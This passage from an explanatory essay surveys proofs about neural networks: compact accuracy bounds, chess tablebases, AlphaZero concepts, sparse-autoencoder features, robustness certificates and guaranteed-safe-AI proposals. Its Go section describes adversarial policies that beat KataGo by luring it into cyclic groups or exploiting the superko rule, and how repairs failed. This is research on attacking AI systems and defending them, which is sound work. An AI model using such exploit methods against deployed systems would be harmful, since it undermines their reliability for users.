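2. It finds the margin M by which the correct answer beats the best rival in the idealized network. The scores depend only on r, so M is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and one run is enough.
3. For each pair, it computes a limit L on how much of that margin the trained network could lose by differing from the idealized one.
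4. It counts the pairs for which M is greater than L. The trained network must be right on all of them.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, whose true accuracy averaged 100 per cent. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every input took 2.20 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, but for about half of them it guaranteed nothing. Few results fell in between, probably because M is the same for every pair, so the pairs tend to pass or fail together.

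Many of the failures occurred because units that should have had the same heights did not, or because some of the pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. All 100 networks fitted the observations behind both earlier accounts, so no one could have used those observations to tell which networks the new explanation failed to cover.

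A verifier based on the coset account guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. This doesn't refute the account, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier they built from it may have been too pessimistic. They also proved that a single unit's encoding of an input has the form their explanation requires exactly when it satisfies both Chughtai's condition and Stander's. Each earlier account was therefore right about individual units, but both were incomplete about how the units work together. The proofs support the combined explanation for about half the networks and leave the rest unexplained.

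This bound tests a model-internal concept much more directly than the zeta-map theorem did, because it is about the network's own parameters rather than an algorithm that people wrote after studying a network. It also doesn't rely on people recognizing the concept. Wu and colleagues had to coin the term "ρ-set", but the verifier only checks whether the permutations shuffle the vectors.

### Compounding structureless errors

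Gross and colleagues identified a serious obstacle to extending the method. In their networks, the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, each with a small part that the explanation covers and a remainder that looks like noise. To keep computation to a minimum, the verifier has to bound the combined effect of the four remainders without multiplying them out.

In their main example, the remainders change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. The bounds are much larger:

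| Method | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the remainders | 1.85 |
| Multiply the largest factor by which each remainder can stretch a vector | about 43 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the remainders (the root of the sum of their squared entries) | 2,732 |

On this scale, raising a number by 1 increases its attention score by about 7. The true error is about a quarter of one such step, so it rarely matters. An error of 43 would be about six steps, and 2,732 would be far more than the whole range from 0 to 63. A proof that has to allow for an error that large guarantees nothing. A more careful method that needs a similar amount of computation lowers the bound to 97, or about 14 steps. The strategy that guaranteed only 31.6 per cent uses a method of this kind.

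The bounds are so loose because errors without a pattern mostly cancel, but a proof has to cover the case where they all push in the same direction. 100 independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in size, while the worst case is 100. The gap widens when one noisy step feeds into the next. If each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the worst case after ten layers is 10.23, roughly a thousand times the error that one layer adds.

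Better interpretability may not remove this obstacle. Finding a hidden pattern in the remainders would help, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors do not build up. In that case, someone could understand all the structure in the network and still be unable to write a short proof. They suggest replacing the worst-case guarantee with an estimate of the typical case, which is the idea behind the heuristic arguments described in a later section.

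### Attempts at larger networks

Researchers have applied the method to a few other tasks. According to Wu and colleagues, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues applied it to modular addition in 2024, after working out how ReLU units can do the trigonometry. Many units approximate an integral whose value is the circle algorithm's cosine score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. This extra factor is close to 0 for some pairs of a and b, so the network needs several values of k to cover them all. Yip and colleagues used this explanation to derive bounds on the network's error that take only linear time to compute.

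In all of this work, people had to write a new proof for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general method that uses a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that one set of features covers many layers. The proof goes through the network layer by layer, bounding the difference between the real activations and those the features predict.

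Interactions between features complicate the proof. To limit the computation, the proof treats each unit as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the contributions of all the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30 per cent of the total. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 80 per cent, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by about 20 per cent.

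The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The recipe gives non-trivial bounds within individual MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. It gives no useful bound for the whole model because the errors are still too large. This appears to be the largest model in which even one layer has a non-trivial bound of this kind. The only complete networks with such bounds seem to be very small ones trained on tasks like finding a maximum or combining permutations.

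Researchers can prove things about larger language models if they settle for much weaker claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a finding about one input, such as that an attention head focuses on the subject of a sentence, and certifies that it still holds when the input's encoding changes slightly. The method works on the first layer of GPT-2. Each certificate covers only encodings close to that of one sentence, so it doesn't show how often the model is right in general.

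### Does a tight bound show that the explanation is right?

A tight bound does not by itself show understanding of the network, since running every input gives the tightest possible bound and explains nothing. Gross and colleagues therefore also measure how much computation a proof takes. But even a proof that takes little computation and gives a good bound may involve very little understanding. The strategy that guaranteed 95.3 per cent accuracy at finding the largest number relied mostly on general properties of attention. Gross and colleagues remark that their proofs began to describe how the network picks out the maximum only when they simplified the attention calculation. Those proofs guaranteed 67.5 per cent at best, so ranking the explanations by their bounds alone would favour one that explains almost nothing.

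A badly wrong explanation is less likely to pass, at least with the verifier for permutations. That verifier compares the trained network's parameters with those of the idealized network, so a good bound means the two sets of parameters are close. It is not enough for the idealized network to give the same answers by another method.

Smaller mistakes in the explanation can leave the accuracy bound unchanged. Suppose the idealized network has a margin of 10, and the explanation mislabels a few units in a way that adds 3 to the error. If the total error stays below 10, the verifier still guarantees 100 per cent accuracy. Correcting the labels would not improve the bound, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. A bound on the scores themselves would be a more sensitive test.

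A formula can also have more than one interpretation. Wu and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of shuffled vectors, but they show that it also amounts to a flat boundary separating the identity matrix from the matrices of the other permutations. Both descriptions give the same idealized network and therefore the same bound, so comparing bounds cannot show which one gives people more insight.

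A poor bound is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, that the verifier is too conservative, or that structureless errors have compounded. Wu and colleagues therefore see proofs and interventions as complementary. A tight bound that takes little compute to verify is strong evidence for an explanation, while a failed intervention counts strongly against it.

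Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are promising because they take several virtues of a good explanation into account, but they also value explanations that connect separate observations or succeed beyond the problem they were made for. The ρ-set explanation has some support of this kind. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another four-dimensional one, and nobody knew why. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so a full circuit takes 25 units for the first and 100 for the second. Networks favour the representations of S₅ in order of the size of their smallest ρ-sets, smallest first. This match supports the explanation without relying on the accuracy bound.

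## Chess and Go programs: exact rules but no feasible proof

The arithmetic networks had an exact definition of the right answer and few enough inputs to test every one. Chess also defines the right answer exactly, but it has too many positions to check them all. Its rules give every position an exact value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly (a win for White, a win for Black or a draw). A claim such as "this kind of move never throws away a win" is therefore either true or false. But nobody can compute the value of most positions, and nobody has stated such a claim for most of the concepts that a chess program has learned.

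### Tablebases as proofs

An endgame tablebase lists the value of every position with a given set of pieces. Programs build it by retrograde analysis, which works backward from checkmate:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
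4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the builders need the smaller tables first. The finished tables are a proof by cases, and like the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, this proof depends on the program being correct.

Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess site Lichess, gives about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight, about 90 times as many. Koistinen (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated that computing White's wins alone would take about three years with 150 hard disks. Another developer in the same discussion thought this far too optimistic and expected the full set to take many decades on one machine. Of the 2,520 eight-piece tables, 792 have exactly one pawn,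 and at a month each, those alone would take 66 years.

The finished set would fill about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes). If each further piece also multiplied the total by 90, the twelve-piece tables would need about 130 million petabytes, and a chess game starts with 32 pieces.

Lichess offers a partial eight-piece tablebase, called op1. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These make up 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but about half of those that arise in real games.

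### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A tree search uses both to explore continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the network for chess concepts that people might not know.

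They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. For a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activations t moves into a preferred line and a rejected line. The researchers looked for a vector v, with few non-zero entries, such that

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t

The score v·z is then at least as high throughout the preferred line. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be advanced.

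They first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The inequalities held for 99 per cent of held-out examples when the concept was the presence of a certain piece, but for only about 76 per cent when it came from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine.

Two filters removed most of the new vectors. One tested for teachability. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

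The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first filter, so fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both.

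"Novel" has a narrow meaning here, because both sets of activations came from AlphaZero's network. The filter compares two collections of games and doesn't measure what chess players know. It could therefore accept a concept that players understand but rarely get to use, or reject one that occurs in human games without anyone noticing.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the scores anonymously:

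| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Puzzles in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

These figures are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players together would have solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. Chance would not usually produce so large a rise, but the fourth player's gain is only one puzzle.

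The test on the grandmasters had no control, unlike the test on the student network. All four grandmasters studied concept puzzles, so they may have improved simply by getting used to AlphaZero's style. The later puzzles may also have been easier. Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, and after studying, the players often mentioned that move in their comments but chose a different one.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop White's bishop to its natural square at once. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to that same square. The pawn push weakens Black's king so much that in one continuation White can safely give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

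### The statement a proof would need

The experiment tested whether a concept helps a student, which is different from proving something about chess positions. To get a theorem, someone would have to say exactly when the concept applies and what it recommends. Let C be the set of positions where it applies, for instance those where v·z exceeds some threshold, and let m(x) be the move it recommends in position x. A natural candidate is:

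*For every legal position x in C, playing m(x) does not worsen the value of x for the player to move.*

This claim is exact once someone fixes the threshold and the rule for m. Checking it case by case would require knowing the values of positions with twenty or thirty pieces, and nobody has a shorter argument.

The theorem might also be the wrong statement to prove. If x is a draw and every sensible move keeps the draw, the theorem holds for both AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's. In the bishop puzzle, AlphaZero's final assessment is that White is slightly better, which is not one of the three values. It is closer to a forecast of the average result between two imperfect players. One could test that forecast by playing many games, but the results would measure those players.

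The statement is also probably false for most useful concepts. A single exception refutes it, though advice that fails once in a thousand positions would still be useful to a player. The meaning of "win" also depends on the rules used. Tournament rules allow a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The move counts to a win in the op1 tables do not take that rule into account, so some of the wins listed there are draws in tournament play.

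### Cyclic groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A cyclic group is one that forms a closed loop, usually with some enemy stones inside.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by self-play, as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a loop of connected stones, then surrounds the loop and captures it. In one game KataGo could still have saved the stones at move 189, but played elsewhere.

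According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It still won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. The attack also worked on several other leading programs, and human experts can carry it out themselves.

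KataGo's games had seemed to support the claim that any group it treats as safe is safe, but they contained too few cyclic groups to test the claim, much as the sampled knots had contained too few long twists. David Wu, who created KataGo, explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that cyclic groups are rare in self-play but come in an enormous number of varieties, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough.

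### Attempted repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three fixes. The first, which KataGo's developers had already made, was to start a small share of the training games from hand-written cyclic positions. The second was to alternate between training an attacker and a defender over nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

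The first two repairs stopped the original attack. Newly trained attackers then beat all three kinds of program. The 47 per cent in the first row comes from an earlier test by Wang's group, which won 188 of 400 games:

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% | 4,096 |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
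| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separate attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

The nine rounds helped somewhat. The separate attacker's win rate fell to 4 per cent when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move, but that attacker had needed less than 5 per cent of the computation spent on the defender. The cyclic attacks differ in details such as the size of the loop and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and defend against all the versions about equally well, while each trained network had evidently learned a much narrower defence.

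In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, playing as though it could then take one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes that recapture illegal. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but Wu found that its raw outputs for these positions did not change when the superko rule did. The rule makes no difference in nearly all positions, so training did little to make the network use it.

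Wu had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local procedure that fails on large groups. The transformer also failed, which is evidence that convolution is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same weaknesses.

In April 2025, a note in KataGo's *Extra Networks* still listed very large groups and capturing races among the things that Go networks generally handle badly. By September 2026 the KataGo project was training new transformer models and reported fast, healthy progress. These models may be more robust, since Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. However, greater strength in ordinary games would not show that they are more robust, because KataGo was already superhuman when the first attack beat it.

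### From small endings to full boards

Some chess concepts do have proofs. Players learn that a king on the sixth rank, directly in front of its own pawn, wins against a lone king no matter whose move it is, unless the pawn is on the edge of the board. This rule covers 660 positions, and a three-piece tablebase confirms all of them. The rule no longer holds if the defender also has a rook, which can often stop the pawn.

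Even if someone confirmed one of AlphaZero's concepts on all the tablebase endings in the same way, it might still fail in the middle of a game. Mathematicians face a similar problem when a conjecture holds in every small case. The conjecture about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials described earlier was true up to S₉ but failed in S₁₀. Generalizing from small cases is riskier in chess. The polynomials have the same definition in every symmetric group, so an argument might extend a result from each size to the next. In chess, an extra rook brings new kinds of move and changes what the other pieces can safely do. Concepts about king safety or control of space may also hardly apply when only seven pieces are left.

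Rules that players trust can fail even in positions that the tables cover. Lichess gives a position from a 2000 game between Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky. Players would expect a draw, because Black's bishop moves on squares of the same colour as the corner behind Black's edge pawn. The op1 table shows that White could have won.

A proof for larger positions needs a reason why the extra pieces don't matter, or why play never leaves the set of positions already covered. The op1 tables have such a reason. With any number of pieces on the board, two pawns that face each other on a file cannot pass without a capture, because a pawn changes file only by capturing. Every move from an op1 position therefore leads either to another op1 position or, by a capture, to a seven-piece position whose value the builders already know.

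A rule that is almost always right cannot replace this argument. For example, promoting a pawn to a queen is nearly always best, and assuming it always is would reduce the number of eight-piece endings needed for one table from 175 to 8. But Lichess points out that some of the resulting values would be wrong.

Something similar is possible in Go on a full-sized board. A life-and-death problem asks whether a group can survive, and often only the nearby points matter. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines 83 such problems that programs solved on the 19 by 19 board. A solver proves the answer with a tree that has a reply to every relevant move and a zone outside which the opponent's moves cannot change the result. The proof holds whatever is on the rest of the board, as long as the zone is the same. Such a proof could confirm KataGo's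 judgment of one cyclic group, but the next group might need a new tree.

For AlphaZero's concepts, nobody has found a comparable reason to ignore the rest of the board. Researchers could still use the tables as a strict test by settling on an exact statement of a concept using endings with up to seven pieces, then checking it against the 5 × 10¹⁴ positions in op1. A single failure would refute the statement as a universal rule. If it held in every position, it would be proved for those endings, but it might still fail with twenty pieces on the board.

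## Features inside language models: why there is usually no theorem to prove

The rules of chess determine whether an exact claim about a chess concept is true, even when nobody can check it. No comparable rules exist for most concepts inside a language model, which is a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. For example, no rules determine whether a passage is sarcastic or about fantasy games. Researchers have extracted large numbers of features from language models, and the evidence for some of them is good, but it is experimental and hard to restate as a theorem.

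### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A network's neurons are the obvious units to study, but they often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the neurons have activations of −1 and 1.73. Taking the dot product of this vector with each direction gives −1, 2 and −1, and replacing negative numbers with 0 gives the correct strengths of 0, 2 and 0. If the first two features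 are both present with strength 1, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is half the correct strength for each. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions when nobody knows them. For a vector x of activations, it computes a strength fᵢ for each feature i and rebuilds x from the strengths:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ

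x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights W, the offsets b and c, and the directions dᵢ to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so that few features are active on any one token. Researchers choose λ and the number of features. Bricken and colleagues tried between 512 and 131,072 features for one layer of 512 neurons. Neither term measures what the features mean or how the language model later uses x.

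After a feature is found, a person or another language model labels it by reading the passages where it is most active and writing a short description. To score the description, researchers often give it to a model that has not seen the activations, ask that model to predict where the feature will be active in new passages, and compare the predictions with the actual activity.

### The evidence for an Arabic-script feature

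One of the best-documented features is A/1/3450, from a transformer with a single layer. Bricken and colleagues label it "Arabic script", which also covers Persian and Urdu. Unlike most labels, this one has a nearly exact test, because the Unicode standard puts Arabic characters in fixed blocks. The researchers used these blocks to estimate how strongly each token indicates Arabic script, and reported several kinds of evidence:

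- **Activating examples.** Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share rises from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent where its strength is above 5.
- **Misses.** Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic-script score. In some places it is inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and another feature is active there instead.
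- **Interventions.** Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens and better at predicting a full stop. Holding it at its maximum after a list of the numbers from 1 to 10 pushed the model's continuation towards Arabic script.
- **Controls.** Only one neuron had any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one such example. The neuron that best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a similar feature, and the two had a correlation of 0.91.

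The interventions are the best of this evidence, because the autoencoder never saw the model's predictions during its training. The match between the two transformers is less informative than it looks, because both learned from the same text and the shared feature might reflect that text more than anything the networks do with it. Bricken and colleagues also picked features that were easy to analyse, and they note that it would be hard to write a simple test for text about fantasy games.

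### Trying to write the theorem

The theorem one would like to prove has this form:

*For every input x in D, the feature is active exactly when C(x) holds.*

For A/1/3450, let C(x) mean that the last token of x belongs to a character in one of Unicode's Arabic blocks. The statement is then false on any ordinary collection of text, because the feature is sometimes active on other tokens and sometimes inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-". Counting the feature as active only above strength 5 still leaves a 2 per cent error, and it makes the feature miss more Arabic tokens.

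A theorem is still possible when the match is only approximate. The relation between a knot's signature and its slope is approximate too, and mathematicians proved a bound on the error. Someone could do the same here if they found a quantity that controls the exceptions. Nobody has found one, but as far as anyone knows the obstacle is practical. One could also settle for a statistical claim, such as that at least 80 per cent of the tokens in D on which the feature is active are Arabic script.

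That claim depends heavily on D. If Arabic script were ten times rarer, but the feature's probability of being active on an Arabic token and its probability of being active on any other token each stayed the same, the share would fall from 81 per cent to about 30. "Natural text" has no agreed definition that specifies the mixture of languages, computer code and chat logs, and next year's text will differ from this year's. This is an obstacle in principle, not just in practice, because more computing power will not supply a definition.

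D could be defined exactly in two ways, but neither is the same as natural text. If D were one fixed file of 40 million tokens, running the model on the file would prove the claim, but only for that file. If D were every possible string of tokens, the theorem would mostly be about gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and nearly all of them are meaningless.

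The concept C is even harder to define exactly. For "text about fantasy games", one could make C exact by letting a trained classifier decide which passages count, but the theorem would then show only that two networks agree. An unfamiliar concept does not even have a rough name to start from. One can always define C(x) as "the feature is active on x", and Lean would accept a one-line proof, but the result would be as empty as the twin prime "theorem" described earlier.

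The theorem needs a definition of C that does not mention the network. An unfamiliar concept can have one. The ρ-sets in the permutation networks could be defined in the vocabulary of group theory even though they were new. No theory of text provides such a vocabulary for most features. Whether a definition is possible in principle depends on the concept. Competent readers disagree about which passages are sarcastic, so no definition of sarcasm could be right about all of them. But an unfamiliar pattern of tokens may well have a short exact definition that nobody has found yet.

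The amount of computation a proof requires is mainly a practical obstacle. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, nobody yet knows how to extend compact proofs to much larger networks. The obstacle could become one of principle if the structureless errors described earlier cannot be avoided.

Finally, a theorem about a model's activations would not connect them to the world. For example, a feature might be labeled "false statement". The sentence "The bridge is closed today" is true on some days and false on others, but its tokens are the same every day, and so are the model's activations. No function of the text alone can therefore match the sentence's truth on every day. Connecting the feature to bridges requires premises about bridges, and better proof methods cannot replace the ordinary evidence those premises need.

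### Judging explanations without a theorem

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on several accounts of good explanation from the philosophy of science to offer a way to compare explanations when there is no theorem. They require an explanation to be possible to refute and to describe a causal mechanism. Among those that qualify, they give most weight to simplicity, success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made, and being hard to vary.

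The last comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if people cannot easily adjust it to fit awkward data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula, in which such an explanation E is a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures how complicated E is. For example, changing the label "Arabic script" to "Arabic script, except for some uses of al-" improves the fit but makes the label longer. The new label is better only if the gain in fit outweighs the extra length. A label that needs a fresh exception for every surprise would score badly.

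By these standards, sparse autoencoders do only moderately well. Their explanations can be refuted, but some features help reconstruct the activations while hardly affecting the model's output, so they act as free parameters. Researchers can also add features whenever the fit is poor, though penalizing the total length of the description, instead of the number of active features, limits this somewhat. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also find few general laws in such work. They wonder whether cataloguing a model's features differs much from naming all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact.

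Nobody has settled how the framework should measure simplicity, so two researchers could apply the same formula with different choices of k and prefer different explanations. But the framework doesn't require a specification of the concept, so it also applies to features with no theorem to prove.

### Tests against random baselines

A good label score could mean that training the autoencoder found something, or that almost any method would have scored well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) reports two tests of this. One of the two tests used artificial activations made from features the researchers had chosen. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder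 has found the right features.

They then turned to real language models and built baselines in which either the feature directions or the pattern of activity had to stay random. The baselines did almost as well as fully trained autoencoders:

| Test | Random baseline | Trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting properties of the text from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
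| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

PatternMiner's random projections had similarly matched its autoencoder. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues went further by randomizing the language model itself, and found that automated label scores were nearly the same for its features as for a trained model's. Text is already highly structured, so even a network with random weights has different activations for Arabic tokens than for English ones. Examples that activate a feature are therefore weak evidence that the model learned a concept.

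These results cast more doubt on the tests than on any particular feature. A random direction in a trained network still reflects some of what the network has learned, so a good baseline score does not mean A/1/3450 is an illusion. But Bricken and colleagues compared that feature with neurons and a second transformer, and comparing it with the best of several thousand random directions would be a harder test.

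Other researchers asked whether the features are useful. In the 2025 AxBench comparison, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model steered it better than sparse autoencoders did, and that a direction computed from the difference between two averages detected concepts better than the autoencoders did. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes beat autoencoder features at spotting harmful requests, and gave work on autoencoders lower priority.

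One reply from defenders came in 2025, when Dana Arad and colleagues argued that the steering tests had used the wrong features. A feature can be active on a topic but have little effect on what the model writes about it. Steering worked two to three times better when they chose features by their effect on the output. This is a good answer to the steering result, but it doesn't address the probing results.

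In the other reply, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues concede much more. They accept that a simple probe is likely to be better when people already have labelled examples of a concept, but they see autoencoders as useful for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to label. For example, researchers can use features to generate hypotheses about which headlines attract more clicks, and then test the hypotheses on other headlines. The support for the finding comes from the headlines, which fits Duede's account of discovery and justification. The test therefore confirms a fact about headlines and leaves open what the model itself represents.

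### Proofs that a network is robust

Researchers have proved exact statements about networks for years by choosing questions that need no concept. The most common is local robustness. For an input x₀ and a small number ε, it states that

*for every x whose entries all lie within ε of those of x₀, the network gives x the same answer as x₀.*

Here D is a small box around one input, and C is agreement with the answer at the centre. Both are exact.

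A simple example is a network that outputs y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and answers "yes" when y is positive. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, y = 1. If each input can vary by up to ε = 0.1, x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. So y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, which proves that the answer is "yes" throughout this range. With ε = 0.3, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, which is too low to prove that the answer is always "yes", although the true minimum is 0.4. The bound is too low because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, when both depend on x₁ and x₂. More careful methods account for this dependence but require more computation.

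In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used an exact method to verify networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with about 300 units. They proved that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter certified much larger networks by averaging a classifier's answers over random noise added to the image. Their certificates apply to the averaged classifier and hold with high probability, not certainty.

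A proof of robustness does not show that the network's answer is right, since a classifier that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust. It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a sentence, because replacing "safe" with "unsafe" changes one word and reverses the meaning.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for proof does without features altogether. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed checking what an AI system does with three components:

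1. A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
2. A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
3. A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

Suppose an AI system plans when to open the gates of a reservoir. The world model might include an upper limit on how fast rain can raise the water, and the specification might require the level to stay below the top of the dam. A verifier could then use the model to check that each plan meets the specification, without anyone needing to know how the network produced the plan. Duede and Davey described the same arrangement for theorems, with an opaque source and a transparent checker. Where the world model gives probabilities, the guarantee would be an upper limit on the chance of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and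 Invention Agency made Dalrymple the director of a £59 million programme based on these ideas.

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world. Nobody has a model of the human body, let alone of society, that is detailed enough to show that a new molecule or a piece of advice will do no harm, and nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one. "Harm" also needs a specification, as much as "sarcasm" does. Supporters can answer that every safety argument relies on some model of the world, and that it is better to write the model down where others can criticize it. They can also start with narrow systems, such as power grids, which engineers already model decently. These answers are convincing for narrow systems, but Dickson's objection still seems right for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions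 of people.

By late 2026, the proofs were the most advanced part of the plan, at least for software, where the world model can be a description of a processor. A processor is far easier to describe than a patient.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this project took a few weeks.

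The project did not need new specifications, because the libraries already had fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watches for crashes. The researchers turned each test into a general statement:

*For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, so no amount of testing could cover them. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these test programs, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

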